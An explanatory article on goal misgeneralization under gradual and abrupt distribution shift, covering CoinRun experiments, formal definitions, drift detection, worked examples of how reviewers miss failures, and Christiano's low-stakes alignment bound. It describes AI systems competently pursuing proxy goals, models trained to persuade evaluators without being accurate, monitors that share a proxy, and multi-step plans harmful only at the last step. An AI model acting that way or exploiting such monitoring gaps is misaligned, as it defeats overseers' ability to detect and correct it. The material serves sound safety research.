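# Gradual and abrupt distribution shift, and when goal misgeneralization becomes observable

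## What goal misgeneralization is and why training does not reveal it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning. A system stays competent in situations unlike those in its training but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training rewarded the right thing. Two groups of researchers established the idea in 2021 and 2022, mostly with small game-playing programs, but the worry behind it concerns much more powerful systems. If a learned goal matches the intended one everywhere in training, developers have nothing to correct, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. Whether it appears through a minor mistake or a serious one depends on how circumstances change, and researchers disagree about that.

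### Training by reward

The early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Developers write the reward but don't specify the behaviour. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it perceives to what it does, and training is in effect a search for a policy that collects a high reward on average.

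That average is taken over the training distribution, which is the range of situations on which developers train a system, together with how often each one comes up. For a game-playing agent, it is the set of practice levels. Current frontier systems go through several stages of training, each with its own distribution. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists pre-training on large bodies of data, fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. After training, the system meets new situations, or familiar ones in new proportions. This difference is called distribution shift.

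Some distribution shift is almost unavoidable, because training data cannot cover every situation a system will encounter. This shift is often harmless. When it does cause harm, the system may lose its competence, which is a capability failure, or it may remain competent but pursue the wrong goal.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Informal discussion of the problem goes back at least to 2016, but this paper gave the first experimental demonstration. It used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. The agent trained on 100,000 generated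 levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

The researchers then placed the coin at random accessible spots and let the trained agent play. It still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles. But it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level, and agents from repeated training runs did the same. (Later experiments moved the coin by degrees.)

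"Move right" was a proxy goal, meaning a goal that earned full reward in training because it coincided there with the intended one. Moving the coin did not show which proxy the agent had learned, since "go to the wall" would have produced the same runs. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. However, the critic, a part of the same network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A single training run had produced two different proxies, moving right in the agent's behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

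A capability failure in the same game looks different. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate one by changing the contrast of the images, which can impair everything the agent does because all of its skill depends on reading the screen. In their experiments, they count a run as a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the images were uncorrupted and the agent kept its skill, but it finished in the wrong place.

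The two failures also differ in how much damage they do. An incompetent agent risks accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards bad outcomes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) examined an existing agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though its input included its past rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, but following the wrong bot earned a heavily negative total.

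### A definition in symbols

To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run. Write τ for the run, that is, the sequence of states and actions. One explanation is that something goal-directed produced it. The other is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule from inputs to actions that optimizes nothing. Each explanation gives the run a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | r) η(r), summed over candidate goals r

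p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here η is a prior, the weight each candidate has before anyone looks at the run. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, its reward under the intended objective R is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its runs. The inequality rules out capability failures, which can also produce low reward.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid world. They generated some runs in which the agent headed efficiently for the goal's former location, and others in which it mostly moved at random. The calculation gave the efficient runs a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed and the mostly random runs about 0.07. But it requires a sensible prior over goals and quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it is of little use for detecting goal-directedness in real systems.

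The definition in Shah and colleagues applies to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out that behaviour. They define a goal as any task that the system's behaviour performs well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires anything. The CoinRun agent can therefore have the goal "move right" simply because that describes what it does.

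### Why no training score can separate the two goals

Write P(s) for the share of situation s in the training distribution, and R(s, π) for the reward that policy π earns in s. The training score of π is then

J(π) = Σ P(s) · R(s, π), summed over all situations s.

Suppose a proxy R′ gives the same reward as R in every situation with P(s) > 0. Every policy then has the same score under both goals, because situations with P(s) = 0 add nothing to the sum, however widely R and R′ differ there. In the CoinRun training levels, any run that touched the coin had also reached the right-hand end, so "10 for the coin" and "10 for the end" rewarded the same runs. More levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. Held-out levels, the usual safeguard against memorization, would not have done so either, because they come from the same distribution.

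So something other than the score determines which goal the system ends up with. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance and on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour proxies fairly often, since a proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal or be rewarded more frequently.

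Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this argument as a lemma. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge badly outside those distributions, and the training method may return any agent that is fully capable on them, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability, and real training methods are more likely to return some agents than others.

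Researchers now study what those leanings do. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some of them on one goal and most on two goals in sequence. They then put two objects in each maze, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which one the agent reached first. Training had never constrained these choices, but they were coherent. A single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. Shape tended to count for more than colour, and values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The mazes are simple, but the results suggest that behaviour outside training can follow regular patterns that the training score does not show.

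Training can fail to reveal goal misgeneralization even when the proxy and the true goal differ on some training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which a small share α of levels separates the two goals. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score. They prove that if α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy in deployment can still score within that margin in training. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and one level in a thousand separates the goals, following the proxy everywhere lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, which few developers would notice.

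Language models can also have an ability they don't use. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model in which further training on questions with one label drove accuracy on the same questions with a different label to zero.

### Wrong goal or wrong reward

A system can also pursue an unintended goal because its reward was wrong to begin with, which is called reward misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers and became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. In such a case, the reward reinforced persuasiveness.

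Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. A system with a misspecified reward scores well because the reward favours that behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. Better feedback helps with a misspecified reward, while goal misgeneralization calls for more varied training situations or different inductive biases. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can have both problems at once.

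The test works for CoinRun because the reward there is a rule in a program, which anyone can apply to a level not seen in training. Human judgements exist only for the cases people judged, so for any other case we have to guess what they would have said. Shah and colleagues run into this problem with InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that giving an informative answer always earned full reward. That would make this a case of goal misgeneralization. But during training the raters were told to put helpfulness first, and they may well have rewarded advice like this. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions had been quite noisy. Shah and colleagues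 leave open whether this was goal misgeneralization, which seems right.

Two theorems from Friedl and colleagues show why behaviour alone can't settle such cases. In their setup, an agent answers questions and an evaluator rewards the answers that seem correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training in a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would approve instead of honest ones. If the evaluator errs only outside training, a capable agent may still end up doing the same. The reward was wrong only in the first case, yet the finished agents can be indistinguishable. Telling them apart requires checking the training feedback for mistaken ratings, which are present if the reward was wrong but not if the agent generalized wrongly from a correct reward.

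### Observable and observed failures

A system that has learned a proxy for the intended goal does not misbehave while it meets only situations in which both goals lead to the same actions. The failure becomes observable once the system's behaviour differs from what the developers intended, though people may not notice it until much later.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent still collected some of the moved coins. They then made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed, because it had been running into coins by accident on its way to the right. Someone who saw only the score could have concluded that the agent was trying to collect coins and sometimes failing. The misgeneralization was observable in any level where the agent ran past a coin within reach, but recognizing it took a person watching the runs or a test designed to detect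 it.

Average scores can hide a failure in the same way. In the case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, the training data already includes levels where the agent goes to the wrong place. A developer could see this by looking at those levels one by one, but they barely affect the overall score.

Something similar happens with deployed language models, although the cause is often unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of models that developers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Anyone who read the conversations could see the errors, though the result does not establish that the models had a misgeneralized goal.

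## What makes a shift gradual or abrupt, and when it gives warning

An observable failure is a useful warning only if people notice it in time to prevent a worse one. Whether they have enough time depends on how fast the system's situations change and how long it takes to find and fix a mistake.

### Kinds of drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) sorts concept drift, the machine-learning term for change in the data over time, by the pattern it follows. In sudden drift, new conditions replace the old ones at once, as when an engineer swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions alternate for a while, as when a reader who used to follow news about houses takes an interest in holiday homes but keeps going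 back to the old topic. Recurring drift brings back earlier conditions, as happens in fashion. A single odd reading is an outlier, which is not drift and calls for no adaptation. Telling an outlier from drift usually takes several readings, so even a good monitoring system detects drift with some delay.

Gama and colleagues also distinguish a change in the correct answers from a change in the inputs alone. Goal misgeneralization requires only a change in the inputs. In CoinRun, the coin's position changed while the reward for touching it stayed the same.

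### Slow compared with what

None of these patterns comes with a fixed speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* measures the speed of a transition by the number of samples it takes, not by the calendar, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains in its account of drift types. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give formal definitions. Let D(t, u) be the distance between the distributions at times t and u. A drift between two stable periods is abrupt if it takes no longer than some duration δ. It is gradual if

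D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ

throughout the transition, so that the distribution never moves by more than μ within a period of length ν. Webb and colleagues leave δ, ν and μ open, because sensible values differ from one application to another. They give a market crash as an example of abrupt drift and a recession as an example of the slower kind.

For early warning, the sensible choice of ν is the time from a failure to its correction, which includes noticing the failure, working out its cause, collecting data, retraining the system and putting the new version into service. A shift is gradual if people can do all this before the next sizeable change, and abrupt if a new kind of situation arrives first. The same six-week change in customers' requests can therefore be gradual for a team that reviews decisions daily and retrains weekly, but abrupt for a team that retrains once a quarter.

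Retraining delay is worth measuring in decisions as well as days. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and is retrained once a week has a delay of up to 70,000 decisions. If the company runs ten times as many copies, the delay rises to 700,000 decisions, even if the outside world changes no faster. Paul Christiano uses a similar measure in *Low stakes alignment*, where the damage possible before retraining has to be small.

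Learning theory gives some support for measuring drift in this way. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) describe a learner that predicts a label on each round and then receives the correct one. The true rule may change between rounds, but the probability that the old and new rules disagree on a random case is at most Δ. The best general result, which they credit to earlier work, is that a learner can hold its error rate at ε if Δ stays below a limit proportional to ε²/d, where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. To halve the error rate, the drift has to be four times slower. For some common sets of rules, no learner can keep up with drift much faster than this.

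Most deployments are less favourable than that setting because the correct answer is seldom revealed after every prediction. The theory also concerns a rule that changes, whereas the intended goal usually stays fixed while the inputs change. The formula therefore doesn't carry over directly, but it does show why what counts as slow depends on how many errors people will accept and how much data a correction requires.

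Late feedback can do little visible harm until conditions change. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) includes a case study on Yearbook, a dataset of school portraits from different years. Before a shift in the data, a model that received its labels three years late did as well as one that received them immediately. During the shift, accuracy fell for all the models, but those with longer delays lost more accuracy and took longer to recover. A company could easily conclude from a period of stable data that its correction process was fast enough to handle a shift.

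Some shifts end before anyone can correct for them. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, when online sales differ from those on most other days of the year. A correction made that week comes too late for the sale, though it may help when the same conditions return.

### How often the goals differ and what a mistake costs

Two quantities matter more than the distance between distributions: the share of decisions on which the proxy and the intended goal require different actions, and the stakes, meaning the most harm a single decision can do. Distance doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, because the same action may serve both goals in most new situations but not in a tiny fraction of them.

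In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a harmful shift, the share of situations that distinguish the true goal from the proxy rises from α in training to β in deployment. A separate constant, C, sets how much reward an agent can lose in such a situation by following the proxy. A policy that gets through training because α is small can lose more than βC on average in deployment.

The average loss is a poor guide to whether a warning will come before a costly failure. If the goals differ on 20% of decisions and each mistake costs $10, the average loss is $2 per decision. The average is the same if the goals differ on 0.02% of decisions and each mistake costs $10,000. But failures occur about once in five decisions in the first case and about once in 5,000 in the second, where even the first failure costs $10,000.

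Either quantity can change slowly or suddenly. If both rise slowly, early failures are likely, because the goals begin to conflict while mistakes still do little harm and people have time to respond before either grows much.

If the share jumps while the stakes stay low or rise slowly, many low-stakes failures appear together. This happened in the CoinRun experiment, where the coin moved in every test level at once and the agent lost only the reward when it ran past. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut points out that heading for the wall is neutral in this game and suggests a modified version in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal, so that the same jump would give no low-stakes warning.

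The outcome is harder to predict when the stakes jump while the share rises slowly. Suppose a company lets a system approve refunds of up to $10 for several months and then raises the limit to $10,000. If the goals conflicted on some of the small refunds, reviewers had a chance to find out. If they conflict only on large refunds, the first failure will be a large one, however long the trial lasted. The amount of warning depends on how many failures occur at low stakes, and a long trial can produce none.

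When the stakes jump together with the share of situations in which the learned and intended goals conflict, the first failure already does serious harm, unless the same conflict happened to arise earlier when less was at stake. Such a joint jump is quite plausible, since a new tool or permission can change both what a system encounters and what it can damage. The extreme case is the problem that Joe Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

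### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and always follows the proxy. On the first day, the proxy and the intended goal require different actions in 0.01% of decisions, and this share rises by 0.01 percentage points each day. The system therefore makes one wrong decision on day one, two on day two, and so on up to ten on day ten, for a total of 55 over the ten days.

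Reviewers check a random 5% of decisions. They can expect to see 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 of the 55 wrong decisions, and the chance that they see none is 0.95⁵⁵, or about 6%. At $10 each, the mistakes made over the ten days cost $550.

More generally, if reviewers catch each failure with probability q, the chance that they have caught at least one after n failures is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5%, this chance passes 50% at the fourteenth failure, on day five, when the total cost is about $140. It reaches 95% at the 59th failure, on day eleven.

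Now suppose that the company moves the system to a new setting. On the first day it makes only 100 decisions there, but the goals differ on 20% of them and each mistake costs $10,000. Reviewers look at the decisions the next day, after 20 failures have cost $200,000. Checking every decision instead of 5% would ensure that they discover the loss, but too late to prevent it.

A sudden rise in stakes can also make a gradual shift costly before reviewers notice any mistakes. Suppose the cost of a mistake in the original setting jumps from $10 to $10,000 at the start of day three. The system has made three mistakes by then, and there is an 86% chance that reviewers have seen none of them. It makes three more on day three, at a total cost of $30,000.

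Abrupt change has the advantage of being easier to detect. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 methods that raise an alarm when a data stream changes. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. In some runs the change was immediate, and in others the altered cases became steadily more common. Most methods did better on the abrupt changes, even though they had longer to detect the gradual ones, where an alarm counted as correct at any time during the transition and for a set period afterwards. The tests assumed that correct labels arrived immediately, which removes much of the delay that matters in practice.

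An abrupt shift may therefore be easy to notice, but the first failure it causes may not be small. In the new setting of the example, a 20% error rate would be hard to miss, but it would have cost $200,000 by the time anyone looked.

People could avoid that loss if they noticed the unfamiliar situations before the failures, but results from CoinRun are discouraging. Plaut describes experiments in which an agent could hand control to a mentor. Several established methods for recognizing unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because moving a small coin changes the image so little. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at each step. This suits a game in which an agent that has gone the wrong way does no harm before it asks for help.

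### What the example takes for granted

The 6% chance of missing every failure assumes that each wrong decision has a 5% chance of being reviewed, independently of the others. Suppose instead that all 55 wrong decisions come from one of a company's 20 branches, and reviewers check every decision at one branch chosen at random. They would still see 2.75 wrong decisions on average, but the chance of seeing none would be 95%.

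The system's own decisions can also determine which cases people check. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of credit, where lenders find out who would have repaid only among the applicants they accept. If a system wrongly rejects good applicants, the error does not appear in the repayment records. The paper also points out that if a review period contains no cases of a rare type, the system's success rate on that type is zero divided by zero. Some monitoring software records this as 1, so a dashboard can show a perfect score on cases that nobody has checked.

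An AI reviewer can check far more decisions than a person can, but Plaut warns that the reviewer may misgeneralize as well. If it has learned the same proxy as the system it reviews, it will approve the decisions that people need to hear about, even if it checks every one.

Reviewers also have to recognize an error when they see one. If they recognize half of the wrong decisions they check, the chance of finding none in ten days rises from 6% to about 25%. If they recognize a tenth, it rises to about 76%. Christiano describes a more worrying version, in which an AI system causes great harm through thousands of small changes. Each change does little harm on its own, but people cannot understand the changes, so none of them serves as a warning.

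Some errors can't be recognized until later. Prati and de Faria note that confirming a fraudulent payment can take weeks. If it takes three weeks to learn that a decision was wrong, a failure on day ten isn't discovered until day 31. By then, the system in the example has made 496 wrong decisions.

Noticing a failure may not be enough to correct it. In one of the maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the agent kept favouring the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, standard training worked once about 1% of levels separated the goals. On day ten of the worked example, the goals differ on only 0.1% of decisions, so retraining on the recent decisions in their natural proportions might change nothing. Developers would probably have to give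 the failures extra weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had some success with training methods that pick out the levels on which an agent loses the most reward. In the cheese game, these methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals.

The $550 total assumes that every wrong decision costs the same. Suppose instead that one in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest cost $10. The average mistake then costs about $1,000, but the chance that the first 55 include a $1 million mistake is only about 5%. Reviewers would usually find a few $10 mistakes and have no reason to hurry.

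Adding up separate mistakes can also be misleading when a system works through a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. A reviewer may consider the harm from each step minor even though the task as a whole is doing serious damage.

Some mistakes also cannot be repaired. Plaut illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent chooses once between two actions without knowing which leads to a high reward forever and which to a low reward forever. If the agent can learn only by trying, it discovers a wrong choice too late for even a fast correction process to help.

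## The case that small failures come first

In "Heaven or Hell", a single choice settles everything. Most of what AI systems do today leaves room for correction. A wrong refund or buggy code does some harm, but someone fixes it and the work goes on. People who expect small failures to come first think that a system with the wrong goal will act on it in some minor matter, and that developers will train on that case and change the system before anything serious depends on it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument precise in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), although he presented it as a simplified version of the alignment problem, not as a forecast.

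### Retraining on what actually arises

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This demanding condition requires, for example, that all the AI systems in the world together cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. If the systems try, developers keep collecting data and retraining them, which changes their behaviour before the damage becomes irreversible.

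Under this condition, developers can train on the situations the system actually encounters and don't have to anticipate every difficult one. When those situations change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts once the new cases are included in the next round of training. Distribution shift then does harm only while the system is adapting, and the harm is small if each decision matters little.

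Online training is an appealing response to goal misgeneralization because it removes the condition that hid the wrong goal, which is that the proxy and the intended goal earned the same score. Their scores differ once a situation that separates them occurs in deployment and enters the training data. A CoinRun agent that kept training on levels with moved coins would lose reward each time it ran past a coin, so "move right" would no longer be a winning policy.

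The repair may not need much data either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers 1,601 methods that AI agents devised for reducing ten failures in small open models. The median training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and for a given failure, larger sets generally did no better. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures. In the previous section's worked example, reviewers found about three wrong decisions in ten days, so the developers would have had to write most of the training examples themselves. They could do that only after working out what had gone wrong.

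### The bound

Christiano's formal version has an AI system that receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility, roughly the value people can expect from the future, if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Three numbers describe the setting:

- ρ is the most that U[t](y) and U[t](y′) can differ for any two outputs y and y′, so it measures the stakes of one decision.
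- k is the retraining delay. Data from step t can influence the system's decision at step t + k, but not earlier.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved. The O means that the formula omits a constant factor.

The definition of U may look odd, because it assumes good behaviour after every decision, including bad ones. But it allows Christiano to divide the total loss into one term per decision. Write y*[t] for the output of an aligned system at step t. Once the real system has produced y[t], the definition assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, so U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]). The intermediate terms then cancel, and

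U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ ( U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) ), summed over all steps t.

The left side is the total loss compared with an aligned system. Each term on the right is the loss from a single decision, counting all its later consequences, and is at most ρ. If developers could compute U exactly, they could use it as the training reward, and the problem would reduce to making a long series of separate decisions well.

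If the omitted constant and ρ are both 1 and k = 10, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000. Each decision can matter by up to 1, so as much as 10,000 is at stake, and the system loses at most 10% of that amount. Over 1,000,000 decisions, the loss is at most 10,000, or 1%. The limit on total loss rises with the number of decisions, but it falls as a share of what the system could have achieved.

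That share is k/√T, so the bound is informative only when T is larger than k². The weekly retrained system of the previous section, with its delay of up to 70,000 decisions, would have to make 4.9 billion decisions before the bound ruled out losing everything. At 10,000 decisions a day, that would take more than 1,300 years.

The formula is probably too pessimistic about delay. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) uses an earlier result in which a constant delay of H rounds increases the loss from order √T to order √(HT). In the proof, H + 1 copies of the learner take turns, and each copy faces a problem without delay because its feedback arrives before its next turn. If the same scaling held here, the weekly retrained system would reach the 10% level after 7 million decisions, or about two years. That is still slow, but both figures are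 worst-case guarantees, and a real system could adapt much faster.

### Where the square root comes from

The √T comes from online learning, the theory of learners that make decisions while they are still learning. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes it as a repeated game in which the learner makes a choice each round and then finds out its loss, which an adversary may have picked. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice it could have stuck to.

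A simple method called online gradient descent takes a small step after each round in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. It works when the losses are convex, which means roughly that they are shaped like a bowl, so that small steps downhill lead towards the lowest point. Let D be the greatest distance between two possible choices, G the steepest slope of any loss, and η the size of each step. After T rounds, the regret is at most

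D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term is the regret from moving from a poor starting point to a good one, which is large if the steps are short. The second is the regret from overreacting to individual rounds, which is large if the steps are long. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two equal, and they add up to GD√T. Hazan's version uses steps that shrink over time, so it doesn't require T in advance, and its regret is at most 1.5 GD√T.

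No method can guarantee regret of lower order than √T for convex losses in general. Hazan shows this with random losses. After T rounds, chance alone will have made some fixed choice look better than average by an amount of order √T, and no learner could have known beforehand which one.

Regret compares the learner with a single fixed choice. This suits goal misgeneralization fairly well, because the intended goal stays the same and one good policy could serve it both before and after the shift. When the best choice itself moves, the guarantee weakens. *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020) gives the best attainable rate as √(T(1 + P)), where P is the total distance that the best choice travels. If the best choice moves by a constant amount in every round, P and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the average loss will ever fall. Christiano's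 comparison also involves some movement, because his aligned model becomes more capable along with the real one, but he expects similar bounds to cover this.

### Why neural networks fall outside the proof

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters. Suppose a robot has learned to pass pedestrians on the right and must now pass them on the left. If its path shifts left in small steps, it will hit the pedestrian before it reaches the other side. A method that follows small improvements may therefore never find the left-hand route, even though that route is no harder than the old one.

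In *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021) proved a regret bound of order √T for deep networks, but only for extremely wide ones whose parameters hardly move from their starting values. The required width grows with the 36th power of the number of examples that the network must be able to fit with arbitrary labels, so doubling that number multiplies the width by about 69 billion. The theorem shows that non-convexity does not always rule out such guarantees, but it is little evidence about the networks that companies deploy.

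Christiano accepts that the bound is unproved for neural networks but gives a heuristic argument for expecting something like it. If stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, fails to find the best possible model, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the useful comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method would anyway need to include an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He says the experiments he knows of broadly fit this picture and that he would change his mind if other experiments did not.

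This argument depends heavily on whether the aligned model is about as easy to find as a misaligned one. If inductive biases favour a proxy goal, as in the cheese game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, online training might eventually correct the goal, but only after many more failures than we would expect from the convex theory.

### When one decision can cost everything

The bound ρk√T is informative only if it is smaller than V, the value of everything at stake. If a single decision can lose everything at stake, then ρ = V and the bound is Vk√T, which is never less than V. Every system satisfies that bound, because no system can lose more than V. With V = 10,000, k = 10 and T = 10,000, for example, the bound is ten million, a thousand times V.

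As in "Heaven or Hell", faster retraining does not help much, even with k = 1. For a related reason, Hazan requires losses to be bounded. If an adversary could make the first loss enormous and all later ones tiny, the learner could never make up for its first mistake.

Longer deployment doesn't always help either. It helped in the earlier example because each new decision added to the total at stake. But a company's survival is worth the same however many decisions its AI system makes. If V stays at 10,000, the bound of 10,000 for a million decisions equals the total at stake.

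The bound also doesn't show that small failures come before large ones, because in a low-stakes setting every failure is small by assumption. Whether real deployments are low-stakes in this sense is an empirical question.

### Objections and replies

Christiano thinks the full alignment problem divides roughly into the low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, wrote in a comment summarizing the post that he did not expect the low-stakes assumption to be true in practice. Both see the assumption as a way to isolate an easier problem whose solution might help with the harder one. Christiano thinks anyone who gets stuck on the easier problem would have got stuck on the full problem anyway. That is a good defence of a research strategy, but it does not show that systems already in high-stakes use are safe. Critics also deny that the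 most important decisions will allow a second try.

Shah came to prefer assuming low stakes to assuming that an AI system is trying to optimize the true reward. Low stakes are a property of the world the system works in, so researchers have less room to assume away the problem they are meant to solve. Another commenter wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano responded to a similar worry by saying that if an algorithm itself creates high stakes, the assumption no longer applies and the designer has to deal with the consequences.

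Developers might also try to make the assumption true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company could argue that an AI agent doing research for it is safe. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. AI systems debate whether each answer or action is right, and the outcome provides the reward for retraining every k steps. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that this setting is low-stakes, partly because the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre. They rely on online training to keep the error rate from drifting upwards, and say this part of the argument fails when a few errors could do great harm. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument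 of this kind.

Harm can also build up through the thousands of small changes that Christiano describes, even when safeguards make every decision low-stakes. He argues that the low-stakes problem is worth solving because assuming low stakes doesn't remove this danger. The bound includes these small harms, but training can reduce them only if the reward reflects them.

The case is different when every step of a plan is harmless except the last. Suppose that a catastrophe requires 100 steps, and that an aligned system would never take the final one. By Christiano's definition, the first 99 steps do no harm, because U is calculated as if behaviour were aligned from then on. The hundredth step causes the entire loss. The setting was high-stakes all along, but someone reviewing the first 99 decisions would have found no failure.

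Buhl and colleagues handle accumulated errors by assuming that each one does as much harm as it could. They ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome, then argue that the system cannot make that many. A hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions between resets and errs in 0.1% of them makes about ten errors. If ten well-chosen errors are enough to sabotage a project, that error rate is too high. Regular resets limit how many errors the agent can combine, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks might miss errors that are harmless individually and harmful together.

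The most serious difficulty is that the training signal has to be right in the new situations. One commenter on Christiano's post observed that the training signal now has to generalize far instead of the system. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective at first, but he concedes that nobody can compute the real utilities, since the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. He would settle for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people know at the time. He meant to isolate the problem of finding a good enough objective.

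Opinions differ on how much of that problem remains. A later reviewer of the post thought that existing techniques had become good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, although without a formal proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is much less optimistic about tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging what a safety experiment implies. For these tasks, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, so training on approval can reinforce incorrect answers. Developers can look for better ways to judge the answers, or they can train on easier tasks and hope that the system generalizes to the hard ones. The second option brings back the uncertainty that online training was supposed to remove.

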